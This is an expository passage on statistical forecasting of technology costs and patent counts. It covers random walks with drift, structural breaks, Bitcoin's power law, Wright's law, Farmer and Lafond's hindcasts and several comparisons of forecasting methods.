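All of these models assume that the future resembles the past in some respect, such as the average slope or the way the slope changes. A structural break violates the assumption. Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls by 0.10 a year for 15 years and then by only 0.03 a year for the next five, with no noise. A forecaster now predicts the cost five years ahead, and the slower rate continues:

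| Method | Estimated yearly fall in log cost | Error of the forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last log change repeated | 0.030 | None |
| Holt, $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.3 | 0.041 | 8% too low |
| Naive | 0 | 16% too high |
| Random walk with drift | 0.083 | 23% too low |
| Holt, $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.03 | 0.092 | 31% too low |
| Regression line | 0.088 | 38% too low |

The regression line does worst even though its slope is not the steepest. Because it is still fitted to the old data, it already lies 17% below the actual cost by the last year. The random walk with drift also has the wrong slope, but it starts from the last actual cost.

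Repeating the last change adapted perfectly to the break, but when the yearly changes are noisy and no break occurs, it is less accurate than using an average drift. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 0.06, which is what Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives for a technology improving by 5% a year. Repeating the last change then gives a five-year forecast of the log cost with a standard error of 0.33, more than twice the 0.15 from using a drift averaged over 20 changes.

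**Shorter windows.** The simplest remedy is to estimate the drift from recent years only. Using the last five changes instead of 20 removes the old slope entirely, but if there was no break, it moderately raises the standard error, from 0.15 to 0.19. The window also affects the prediction interval. In Nau's example of the dollar-euro exchange rate, the 95% interval four weeks ahead runs from 1.350 to 1.486 when the volatility is estimated from ten years of data, and from 1.306 to 1.530 when it is estimated from the last year and a half. Trying several windows and keeping the one with the most pleasing forecast does not improve the forecast.

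A damped trend lets a forecaster allow for a slowdown without predicting when it will happen. If the trend continues, the forecasts will have a systematic error. In the five-cost example, if the average rate of decline persists, the cost five years ahead will be 21 dollars, and the damped forecast of 31 dollars will be about 50% too high.

**Intervention terms.** If the forecaster knows when something changed, a regression with ARIMA errors can include a variable for it. For a one-time jump, the variable is 0 before the date and 1 afterwards. Suppose a new tariff raises the log of a technology's cost by 0.30 in one year, and the data cover 15 yearly changes. Without the variable, the jump shifts the estimated drift by 0.02 a year and a ten-year forecast by 0.20. For a change of slope, the variable counts the years since the break. In a random walk model, only the years after the break help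 estimate the new slope, so the forecast is no more precise than one fitted to a short window. A forecaster who searches the data for the break date also may mistake noise for a break.

Exponential smoothing can also account for planned events, such as a price change or a product launch. Gardner describes a version with an extra index, similar to a seasonal factor, for events that recur. When no past data exist to estimate an event's effect, the forecaster usually has to adjust by judgement. Gardner cites a recommendation to make this adjustment inside the smoothing equations rather than correct the forecast afterwards.

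None of these remedies predicts a future break. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost data but judged that they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They based this judgment on hindcasts of 53 technologies.

Saturation is a slowdown that comes from approaching a limit. Suppose the share of households with a device goes from 12% to 18%, 27%, 38% and 50% in five years, along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%. Five years later the curve reaches 92%. A random walk with drift on the logarithms forecasts 300%, and repeating the last yearly increase gives 111%. Damping that increase by a factor of 0.8 each year gives 83%, which is possible, but the damping parameter contains no information about the ceiling. If the ceiling is known, the forecaster can model $\ln(y/(1-y))$, where $y$ is the share, which keeps every forecast below 100%. If the ceiling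 has to be estimated from early data, the estimate adds another source of error, as comparisons with S-curves on adoption data show.

### A test on Bitcoin prices

Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, tested several of these assumptions on Bitcoin's daily price from August 2010 to March 2026, an extreme series that rose by about six orders of magnitude. Some analysts have proposed that the price $P$ follows a power law, $P\propto t^{k}$, where $t$ is the time since Bitcoin started in January 2009. This is a deterministic trend that forms a straight line when both price and time are plotted on logarithmic scales.

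Baquero and Menezes fitted each model at 11 yearly cutoffs, from January 2014 to January 2024, using only earlier prices. They then forecast the price 1 to 24 months ahead. The typical errors (root mean square) are in base-10 logarithms of price, so 0.3 means a factor of 2 and 1 means a factor of 10:

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.087 | 0.172 | 0.265 | 0.510 | 0.675 |
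| Power law | 0.367 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.375 | 0.349 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.386 | 0.737 | 1.162 |
| Holt's method (ETS) | 0.113 | 0.301 | 0.526 | 1.039 | 1.881 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.120 | 0.277 | 0.511 | 1.057 | 2.366 |

The naive forecast was best at one and three months, and the power law was best at 12 to 24 months. At the longer horizons, the power law was significantly better than drift, Holt's method and automatic ARIMA at the 5% level, but not significantly better than the naive forecast (p-values between 0.08 and 0.20). The naive forecast had a smaller error than those three standard methods at every horizon in the table, even though it predicted no growth for an asset that grew enormously.

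Automatic ARIMA failed because it chose $d$ = 2 at 9 of the 11 cutoffs (see the table of long-run forecasts), so it projected the latest slope in a straight line. The prices are daily, so a 24-month forecast covers about 730 steps, and a small error in the daily slope becomes very large over that many steps. The typical error was a factor of more than 200. Yearly or monthly data would have required far fewer steps.

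The power law may have outperformed the other methods largely because its growth slows over time. With an exponent of 5.64, which Baquero and Menezes estimate from the whole series, the predicted price multiplies by 2.8 in Bitcoin's sixth year and by 1.4 in its sixteenth. A random walk with drift projects the average growth of the whole past, including the early years of very rapid growth. The study did not include damped-trend smoothing, which is designed for slowing growth.

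A more flexible curve, the sum of three S-shaped waves, fitted the past much better than the power law, but its error at 24 months was more than twice as large. Baquero and Menezes conclude more generally that when breaks occur at unpredictable times, the best long-range model is often one that averages over them, even if another model fits the past more closely.

One asset gives weak support for a lesson that broad. Each horizon has only 11 errors, and because the 24-month forecasts overlap, they cover only five or six separate periods. Although each model's parameters came only from earlier data, analysts proposed the power law after seeing much of the price history used to test it. Bitcoin also attracts such analysis because it survived and its price rose so far. Baquero and Menezes used the Diebold-Mariano test, which Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*,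 stresses was designed to compare forecasts, not models. The test supports the claim that these power-law forecasts were more accurate for Bitcoin in these years, but it does not establish that Bitcoin's price follows a power law, let alone that a technology's cost does.

The danger of $d$ = 2 at long horizons is better supported because it follows from the algebra and does not depend on Bitcoin. The slowing curve may well have beaten constant drift only because Bitcoin's early growth was impossible to sustain. Many technologies' costs have fallen at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, and a curve that assumes a slowdown would have forecast them less accurately than constant drift.

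## Forecasting technology costs with a random walk

Moore's law began as a forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Farmer and Lafond use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Earlier researchers usually fitted this pattern with a regression line through the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift. They assume that all technologies follow the same kind of process, but that each has its own drift $\mu$ and its own $K$, the standard deviation of its yearly changes in log cost.

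They call this a bold assumption, and they need it because the series are short. Fifteen yearly costs contain only one complete ten-year outcome, so a forecaster can't tell from a single technology whether 95% prediction intervals contain the actual cost 95% of the time. If dividing by $K$ gives every technology's errors the same distribution, the forecaster can pool them to check.

### Which technologies the test covers

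Farmer and Lafond left 13 of their 66 cost series out of the hindcasts because the average yearly decline was not statistically significant at the 10% level. The 13 include crude oil, motor gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, whose log cost rose by an average of 0.13 a year. They also include Brazilian ethanol, whose cost fell by an average of about 5% a year but too erratically to pass the test.

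This selection probably makes the method look better than it is. The significance test used each whole series, including the years the hindcasts were predicting. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back would have produced very bad forecasts, but such a technology also tends to fail the test and be excluded. Someone who picks a technology today because its cost has been falling can't rule out a later reversal in this way. Excluding technologies with flat costs matters less, since a random walk with a drift near zero may describe them well. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that coal prices are consistent with such a random walk.

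They checked whether the results depended on particular technologies by repeatedly discarding a random half of the 53 they had kept, and the forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way. But this check can't show how the 13 technologies they had already dropped would have affected the results.

The database is also selective, since its builders collected whatever series they could find in the literature, many of them from published experience curves. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used most of the same data and warned of a strong sample bias. According to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. One of their examples is carbon capture and storage,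 which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

Way and colleagues therefore use different models for the two groups. For oil, coal and gas prices, they use an AR(1) model because these prices behave roughly like a random walk for about a decade but tend to return to an average over longer periods. For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), they use a model in which costs keep falling as production accumulates. The forecaster has to decide which group a technology belongs to before forecasting, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts do not test that decision.

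### The variance of a forecast error

Suppose a forecaster has $m$ yearly changes in log cost, which takes $m+1$ years of data, and wants to forecast $h$ years ahead. (In the seasonal models, $m$ was the length of the cycle.) The future value is the latest value plus $h$ years of true drift plus $h$ new shocks:

$$y_{t+h} = y_t + h\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\varepsilon_{t+i}$$

The forecast uses the estimated drift $\hat\mu$, the average of the $m$ past changes:

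$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_t + h\hat\mu$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error:

$$y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = h(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\varepsilon_{t+i}$$

Each shock has variance $K^2$, so the sum of $h$ independent shocks has variance $hK^2$. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ changes and has variance $K^2/m$, which becomes $h^2K^2/m$ when multiplied by $h$. The error in the drift comes from past shocks and the sum contains only future ones, so the two parts are independent and their variances add up:

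$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term, $h$, would remain even with an infinitely long history. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon because that error is repeated every year. The terms are equal when the horizon in years equals the number of past yearly changes in the data. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, they are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the variance comes from the estimated drift.

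Standard ARIMA intervals include only the first term of the forecast error variance. When the horizon $h$ equals the number of past changes $m$, the true variance is twice the variance these intervals use, so an interval labelled 95% contains the actual cost only about 83% of the time. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, this falls to about 62%.

Those percentages assume the forecaster knows $K$, but in practice $K$ is also an estimate, and in a short series it can easily come out too small. To allow for this, the forecaster replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With five changes, the 95% interval then extends 2.78 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. Together, the two corrections double the width of a five-year forecast interval based on five changes.

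In units of the estimated $K$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The extra factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33. It is infinite for three, so the method needs at least four.

### What the hindcasts found

For each hindcast, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and $K$ from only the latest five changes. They chose such a short window to get as many test forecasts as possible, and did not recommend it for real forecasts. The number of forecasts rises steeply with series length. A 15-year series yields 45, while the 79 years of milk data yield 1,270, a fifth of the 6,391 total. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

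Because the forecasts overlap, ordinary significance tests would have been misleading. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated many datasets with the same series lengths, drifts and values of $K$ as the original, and ran the same hindcasts on each. This gave the range of average errors to expect if the model were true.

The errors grew with the horizon $h$ almost as predicted, roughly in proportion to $h+h^2/m$. But the average squared error was about twice what the model predicted, so a typical error was about 40% larger than expected. Simulations of a random walk with independent shocks almost never produced errors that large.

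Positive correlation between successive changes fitted the gap better than two other explanations, since it raises the errors by a similar proportion at all medium and long horizons. Occasional very large shocks could not explain the gap, because in simulations they raised the errors mainly at short horizons. Shocks with very long-lasting correlations would have made the errors grow faster with the horizon than they did.

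### Adding autocorrelation

Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that log costs follow an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, in which each shock also adds $\theta_1$ times its size to the next year's change. They kept the old forecast, the latest value plus $h$ times the average change, and calculated how large its errors would be if this model were true. If $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of one shock, the error variance is

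$$\sigma^2\left[-2\theta_1+\left(1+\frac{2(m-1)}{m}\theta_1+\theta_1^2\right)\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)\right]$$

The variance of a yearly change is $K^2=(1+\theta_1^2)\sigma^2$. Setting $\theta_1$ to zero gives the earlier formula. For long horizons and long histories, Lafond and colleagues simplify the result to

$$K^2\,\frac{(1+\theta_1)^2}{1+\theta_1^2}\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The fraction in front is larger than 1 when $\theta_1$ is positive. Each shock then moves costs in the same direction in two consecutive years. The year-to-year variance doesn't account for this correlation, so $K$ understates how far costs can move in the long run.

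Farmer and Lafond used one value of $\theta_1$ for all technologies and tried two ways of choosing it:

| $\theta_1$ | Where it comes from | Multiplies long-run variance by | Agreement with the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent shocks | 1.0 | Strongly rejected |
| 0.25 | Weighted average of the technologies' own estimates | 1.5 | Errors too large at horizons of one to six years |
| 0.63 | Chosen to match the size of the hindcast errors | 1.9 | Good at nearly all horizons |

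Farmer and Lafond also compared the whole distribution of scaled errors with the predicted t distribution. The errors were consistent with the prediction when $\theta_1$ was 0.63 (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21) but not when it was 0.25 (p-values of 0.001 to 0.011). The good fit at 0.63 is weaker evidence for the model because they chose that value to fit the same errors. Still, a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and there was no guarantee that any value would.

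The large difference between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that autocorrelation is only part of the explanation. Even the 0.25 may come from yearly averaging. Suppose a technology's log cost follows a random walk with independent daily shocks, and a statistician records its yearly average. A mid-year shock affects only half of that year's average, and the rest of its effect appears in the next year's. The yearly changes then have an autocorrelation of 0.25 at lag one, which corresponds to a $\theta_1$ of 0.27. After Farmer and Lafond excluded eight suspect estimates near 1 or −1, the plain average of the other 45 was also 0.27. Not every series in the data consists of yearly averages, so the close match may be partly luck.

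An artefact of averaging still widens the correct prediction interval, because the formula uses a $K$ estimated from the averaged data. A $\theta_1$ of 0.27 raises the long-run variance by half, so something else must account for the rest of the roughly twofold gap. Drifts that change over time are an obvious candidate. Lafond and colleagues write that they added moving-average noise partly to raise the theoretical errors to the observed level. The value of 0.63 is therefore better understood as a safety factor for intervals than as a measure of how costs respond to shocks.

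The coefficient has little effect on forecast accuracy. When Farmer and Lafond used it to adjust the forecasts, the best values were 0.26 for one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. Even at one year, the adjustment reduced errors by only a few percent.

Smoothing the level does not help either. A positive $\theta_1$ corresponds to an $\alpha$ above 1, so the best permitted value is 1, which leaves the latest cost unsmoothed. Averaging it with older costs would move the forecast in the wrong direction, because part of the latest shock's effect has not yet appeared in the cost.

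### How much history to use

To find out whether older data did more good than harm, Farmer and Lafond repeated the hindcasts with longer windows. The errors kept falling up to 16 changes, the longest window in their main comparison. The fall was roughly what the formula predicts for a constant drift. Ten years ahead, $h+h^2/m$ drops from 35 with four changes to 16.25 with 16, which makes a typical error about a third smaller. (The errors they plotted fell by more than that, because a longer window also improves the estimate of $K$ by which they divided.)

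Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for windows longer than 16 changes. Windows of up to 35 gave similar results, but only five technologies had enough data for the longest. Across these technologies, the gain from averaging more years outweighed the harm from including outdated ones, so a forecaster with no specific evidence of a break should use the full series.

At long horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias was not significant, even at the 10% level, for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. For longer forecasts there was some evidence of bias, but it came from few technologies.

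### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules using 34 yearly prices up to 2013, or 33 changes. The estimated drift was −0.10 and $K$ was 0.15. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the forecast for 2030, in 2013 dollars, is

$$0.82\times e^{-0.10\times17} = 0.15$$

The forecast of 15 cents is a median, with equal chances of a higher or lower price. The uncertainty depends heavily on which sources of error the forecaster includes:

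| Included in the interval | Standard deviation of log price | 95% interval for 2030 | Chance of no fall by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 0.62 | $0.04 to $0.50 | 0.3% |
| Also the error in the drift | 0.76 | $0.03 to $0.67 | 1.3% |
| Also $\theta_1$ = 0.25 | 0.91 | $0.03 to $0.90 | 3.1% |
| Also $\theta_1$ = 0.63 instead | 1.03 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5.0% |

The first row is the standard interval for a random walk, and the last is Farmer and Lafond's model. The median is the same in every row, but the chance that solar modules are no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is 17 times as high in the last row as in the first. This difference matters to a planner deciding how much to spend on a backup technology, but a planner who needs only a central estimate can ignore it.

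The average of the possible prices is also higher than the median, because an upward error in the logarithm raises the price by more dollars than an equal downward error lowers it. Under the model in the last row, the average for 2030 is about 26 cents. Someone budgeting for many independent projects of this kind would need the average.

The same calculation can compare two technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not improving on average. Solar's median cost falls to the competitor's after $\ln(3)/0.10$, or 11 years, in 2024. The volatility of the competitor's cost does not affect that date, but it does affect the probability that solar is cheaper in a given year. If the competitor's $K$ is also 0.15 and the two costs move independently, solar has a 66% chance of being cheaper in 2030. If the competitor's $K$ is 0.05, the chance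 is 71%.

Way and colleagues report that the cost of complete solar systems, which includes installation and other equipment as well as modules, fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, to about a fifth of its starting value. A forecast with a drift of −0.10 would have put the 2020 cost at 37% of its starting value, nearly twice the actual cost, which is an error of 0.63 in logarithms. An error of this size is unremarkable, because the error of a ten-year forecast based on 30 past changes, with the $K$ and $\theta_1$ used above, has a standard deviation of 0.74. The check is rough, because the drift and $K$ come from module prices and from data that run three years past 2010.

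At the start of the 2010s, a regression line would have given a different forecast from a random walk. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a regression line to the cost of household solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Material costs had recently pushed the cost above the line, so their forecast for the first year was well below the last observed cost. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. A random walk would have started from the high 2009 cost. The steep fall in system costs after 2010 is consistent with either a return to the old line or a permanently faster decline.

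### When production data help

An experience curve forecasts cost from cumulative production instead of time. Nagy and colleagues compared the two approaches in hindcasts of 62 technologies, along with four other rules from the literature. They fitted each rule as a regression on all the data available at the time of the forecast:

| Rule | Predicts cost from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
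| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar |
| Moore's law | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit to the past, poor forecasts |

The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between rules. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus rule from the formal comparison because its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent. When time and cumulative production rise together, a regression cannot separate their effects, and its coefficients can fit past data closely but forecast badly.

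The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why Wright's and Moore's laws give such similar forecasts. Let $x_t$ be the logarithm of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues write Wright's law in terms of yearly changes:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\omega(x_t-x_{t-1})+\eta_t$$

Here $\omega$ is the percentage change in cost for a 1% rise in cumulative production, and $\eta_t$ is a shock. If $x_t$ rises by the same amount $r$ every year, the right-hand side is a constant plus a shock, which is a random walk with drift $\mu=\omega r$. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated an $\omega$ of −0.380 and an $r$ of 0.318 from 41 years of data. Multiplying these gives −0.121, the same as the drift they estimated from prices alone, so the two methods gave almost identical forecasts.

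Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when annual production fluctuates, because one unusual year changes the running total little. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation for this effect. If annual production grows by 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

Their formula for the error variance identifies the cases in which production data can help. Let $r_p$ and $s_x$ be the mean and standard deviation of past yearly growth in cumulative production, and $r_f$ its average future growth, all in logarithms. The variance is

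$$\sigma_\eta^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{s_x^2+r_p^2}\right)$$

If production growth was perfectly steady and continues at the same rate, the last fraction is 1 and the formula is the same as for the random walk, so production data don't improve the forecast. Uneven past growth reduces the fraction, because seeing how costs respond to both fast and slow growth gives a better estimate of $\omega$. The reduction is negligible for most of the chemicals in the data and about 15% for solar.

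Titanium sponge, an unrefined form of the metal, is a more favourable case. The growth of its cumulative production averaged 0.24 a year with a standard deviation of 0.20, which reduces the fraction to 0.60. Production also explains some of the yearly changes in cost, reducing the standard deviation of the unexplained part from 0.099 to 0.075. With 17 past changes, a ten-year forecast that uses production has a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.39 for the random walk. Uneven growth does not guarantee an improvement, however. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew even more erratically, but accounting for it left slightly more unexplained noise than the random walk did.

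These calculations assume that the forecaster knows future production. Lafond and colleagues made the same assumption in their hindcasts of 51 technologies, which applied Wright's law to actual cumulative production. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than the random walk, mainly at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in doing so could easily cancel such a small gain.

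*From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, illustrates how much a cost forecast can depend on the production forecast. It projects that the average cost per kilogram will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 by 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year. That is the average growth rate from 2010 to 2025, with 2010 chosen as the starting year because of a structural break around then. To avoid relying on such choices, the study also forecasts cumulative payload from its own past values. This requires the same kind of time-series method as before, applied to production instead of cost.

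Experience curves are more useful when production growth is likely to change. Suppose the growth of cumulative solar production halves, from 0.318 to 0.159 a year in logarithms. With $\omega$ at −0.38, Wright's law predicts that modules will cost 55% of their present price after ten years, while the random walk still predicts 30%. A government considering a subsidy also needs to estimate how a change in production would affect costs, which it cannot do with a model based only on past costs.

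Wright's law gives a reliable answer only if production actually drives costs down. Lafond and colleagues stress that the evidence shows correlation, not causation, since falling prices may increase sales and research spending may affect both. They also cite work on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even when production, or patenting as a measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. Way and colleagues chose Wright's law for their main results because they expected greater effort to have greater effects, but they reached similar overall conclusions with Moore's law.

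Predicting when growth will slow is difficult too. Forecasters use S-curves for this, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating them. *Forecasting Technological Progress* (Lafond, 2025), a synthesis of a decade of research on cost and performance trends, cites work in progress on how predictable the spread of technologies is.

Experience curves also depend on assumptions about how experience passes between regions and product types. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies electrolysers, finds that different reasonable assumptions lead to materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate. The random walk needs no such assumptions because it uses only the cost series.

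### Comparisons with experts and energy models

In an expert elicitation, specialists estimate a range of future costs and the probability of each part of the range. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such forecasts with statistical ones for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to generate the statistical forecasts from various past years, then checked the forecasts against 2019 costs. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the statistical medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

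Both approaches overestimated costs for most of the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. Such changes affect many technologies at once, so six energy technologies over at most ten years provide much less evidence than six independent cases would. Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon hindcasts had the opposite error, with progress slightly slower than forecast. Together, the two results give no reason to adjust all forecasts in the same direction.

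Meng and colleagues found that experts again generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the statistical methods did. The experts' earlier ranges had too often excluded the actual cost, so their narrow ranges for 2030 look like overconfidence. The statistical ranges are wider partly because they reflect how much costs have varied in the past.

The large computer models that inform climate policy were much less accurate on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. A simple Wright's law forecast published in 2010 was far closer to solar costs in 2020 than any projection from these models or the International Energy Agency at the time.

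The comparison is somewhat unfair, because modellers present these projections as consequences of particular scenarios, not as forecasts. Many of the models also put a floor on costs, and actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for these floors. A random walk on log costs has no floor except zero.

Way and colleagues also used Wright's law to run their own hindcasts, with prediction intervals. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the series was short and volatile, but the intervals were wide enough to reflect this.

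A new technology may have no usable cost series. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an alternative from Sievert and colleagues. They ask experts how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised for each site, then use the answers to pick a range of learning rates from technologies with similar features. Experts can judge complexity and customisation more reliably than future costs. When Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

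## Tests on patents, publications and performance measures

Cost forecasters have mostly used the simplest ARIMA model with a trend, the random walk with drift. Tests of larger ARIMA models and of Holt-Winters come mainly from patent and publication counts. Tsai and colleagues searched two databases in October 2022 and found 5,498 articles. They read 327 in full and kept the 25 that described their methods and data clearly and tested the forecasts on a hold-out sample. They left out studies of adoption. Five of the 25 used ARIMA and three used exponential smoothing. Two used both, which leaves six studies:

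| Series | Methods compared | Held out | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software and AI patents, three groups, 1996–2013 | ARIMA, Holt-Winters | 15 months | Differed between groups |
| US laser patents, 1976–2014 | ARIMA, a growth curve | 93 months | ARIMA |
| Patents on two welding processes | ARIMA, smoothing, five growth curves | 3 years | ARIMA for one, a growth curve for the other |
| Robotics papers in eight areas, 1996–2019 | ARIMA, three neural networks | 3 years | A neural network |
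| Papers using certain biomedical terms, 1965–2010 | Smoothing, regression, machine learning | 10 years | Machine learning |
| Lifespans of deep-space probes | ARIMA, ARIMAX | 15% of the data | ARIMAX |

Tsai and colleagues report which method won each test but not by how much. They list no naive forecast among the methods in any of the six studies, so a winning method may only have beaten a poor alternative.

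Each study also split its data at a single date. A three-year hold-out gives three errors per series, but they are far from independent because a shock in the first year affects all three. In a random walk, the errors two and three years ahead have a correlation of 0.82. If a series jumps upward in the first held-out year, the method with the highest forecast will probably be the most accurate in all three years.

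### Patents on single technologies

Smith and Agrawal (2015), in *A Comparison of Time Series Model Forecasting Methods on Patent Groups*, compared ARIMA with Holt-Winters on three groups of patents: artificial intelligence, databases and data structures, and control systems. According to Tsai and colleagues, both methods gave acceptable forecasts and neither was best for every group. This would be expected if the two methods were about equally accurate, but the test covered 15 months, little more than one seasonal cycle, and could easily have missed a modest difference.

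In the laser study, You and colleagues (2017) fitted their models to 372 months of patents, up to March 2007, and forecast the next 93 months, a much longer hold-out. They compared ARIMA with the Bass model, a growth curve first used for sales of new products, in which the monthly count rises to a peak and then declines. ARIMA was more accurate for both the monthly and the cumulative counts. The best models were ARIMA(0,1,1) for the monthly counts and ARIMA(0,2,3) for the cumulative ones.

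These two wins are nearly the same result, because differencing a cumulative count once gives the monthly count. An ARIMA(0,2,3) model of the total is therefore an ARIMA(0,1,3) model of the monthly figures. If the monthly model had no constant, it was also equivalent to simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same number for all 93 months. A flat forecast can beat a Bass curve simply because patenting did not decline when the curve predicted. Comparing ARIMA with the average of the last twelve months would have shown whether it added anything.

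In *A Detailed Forecast of the Technologies Based on Lifecycle Analysis*, Oliveira, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) studied two ways of welding with a continuously fed wire. Gas metal arc welding (GMAW) dates from the 1950s and had 11,352 patents in their data. Cold metal transfer (CMT), a variant that puts less heat into the metal, dates from the early 2000s and had 535. The researchers used yearly cumulative patent counts and excluded Holt-Winters because the data had no seasonal pattern.

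For both gas metal arc welding (GMAW) and cold metal transfer (CMT), the study picked the time-series method and the growth curve that best fitted the past, then compared only those two on data from 2017 to 2019. Automatic ARIMA was more accurate for GMAW, and the Richards curve, a flexible S-shaped curve, was more accurate for CMT. The study seems to have picked the two methods using the whole series, including those three years, so the test was not fully out of sample.

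The publication delay also distorts the result. Oliveira and colleagues collected the data in July 2020 and assigned each patent to the year of its first filing. Patent offices had not yet published most applications first filed after January 2019, so the 2019 figure, one of only three test values, was almost certainly far too low. That error favours models whose curves level off. Ending the test in 2018 would have avoided most of the problem.

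Cumulative counts make almost any forecast look accurate. Suppose a technology has 10,000 patents and gains 600 more next year. A forecast of 300 new patents is 50% too low, but the cumulative forecast of 10,300 is less than 3% below the actual total of 10,600. The naive forecast is not a useful baseline for cumulative counts because it repeats the latest total, which implies no new patents. A fairer baseline assumes that each future year adds as many patents as the last observed year.

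Oliveira and colleagues estimated each technology's maturity from the bends in the fitted curve. ARIMA produced no usable result for GMAW, so they used a growth curve that had performed worse in the hold-out test and concluded that GMAW was still in its growth phase. They judged CMT to be mature and possibly close to saturation. But their Richards curve for CMT levels off at about 1,886 patents, three and a half times the number in the data, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

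### What patent offices have found

The number of filings itself matters to a patent office because it determines the office's workload and fee income. The European Patent Office (EPO) forecasts its filings every year for its budget. In *Use of Information Criteria for finding Box-Jenkins Time Series Models*, Hingley and Dikta tested automatic model selection on this series, using 13 overlapping 20-year windows that ended between 2006 and 2018. They forecast up to five years ahead from the end of each window.

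For every window, they fitted ARIMA models with up to four autoregressive and four moving-average terms, discarded those whose residuals failed tests for normality or autocorrelation, and kept the model with the lowest AIC. They did the same with models that predict the change in filings from its own past values and from growth in world GDP and research spending. To forecast with these models, they extended the growth rates of GDP and research spending along straight lines fitted to the previous ten years. The errors below are percentages of actual filings:

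| Years ahead | ARIMA, mean | With GDP and R&D, mean | ARIMA, median | With GDP and R&D, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Hingley and Dikta conclude that the models with economic data usually forecast better. These models have slightly lower mean errors, but the median errors are the same one year ahead, and ARIMA's are lower two and three years ahead. The means are higher than the medians largely because of a few very bad forecasts, and Hingley and Dikta single out those made from the windows ending in 2008 and 2009. The five-year figures come from at most nine windows, which overlap heavily, so neither approach has a clear lead.

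The models that used economic data may also have had an unfair advantage, because Hingley and Dikta used GDP and research figures as published in early 2019, whereas a forecaster in 2009 would have had only preliminary figures for the latest years. And the models were large for the amount of data. The one chosen for the first window had nine coefficients, estimated from 20 years of filings.

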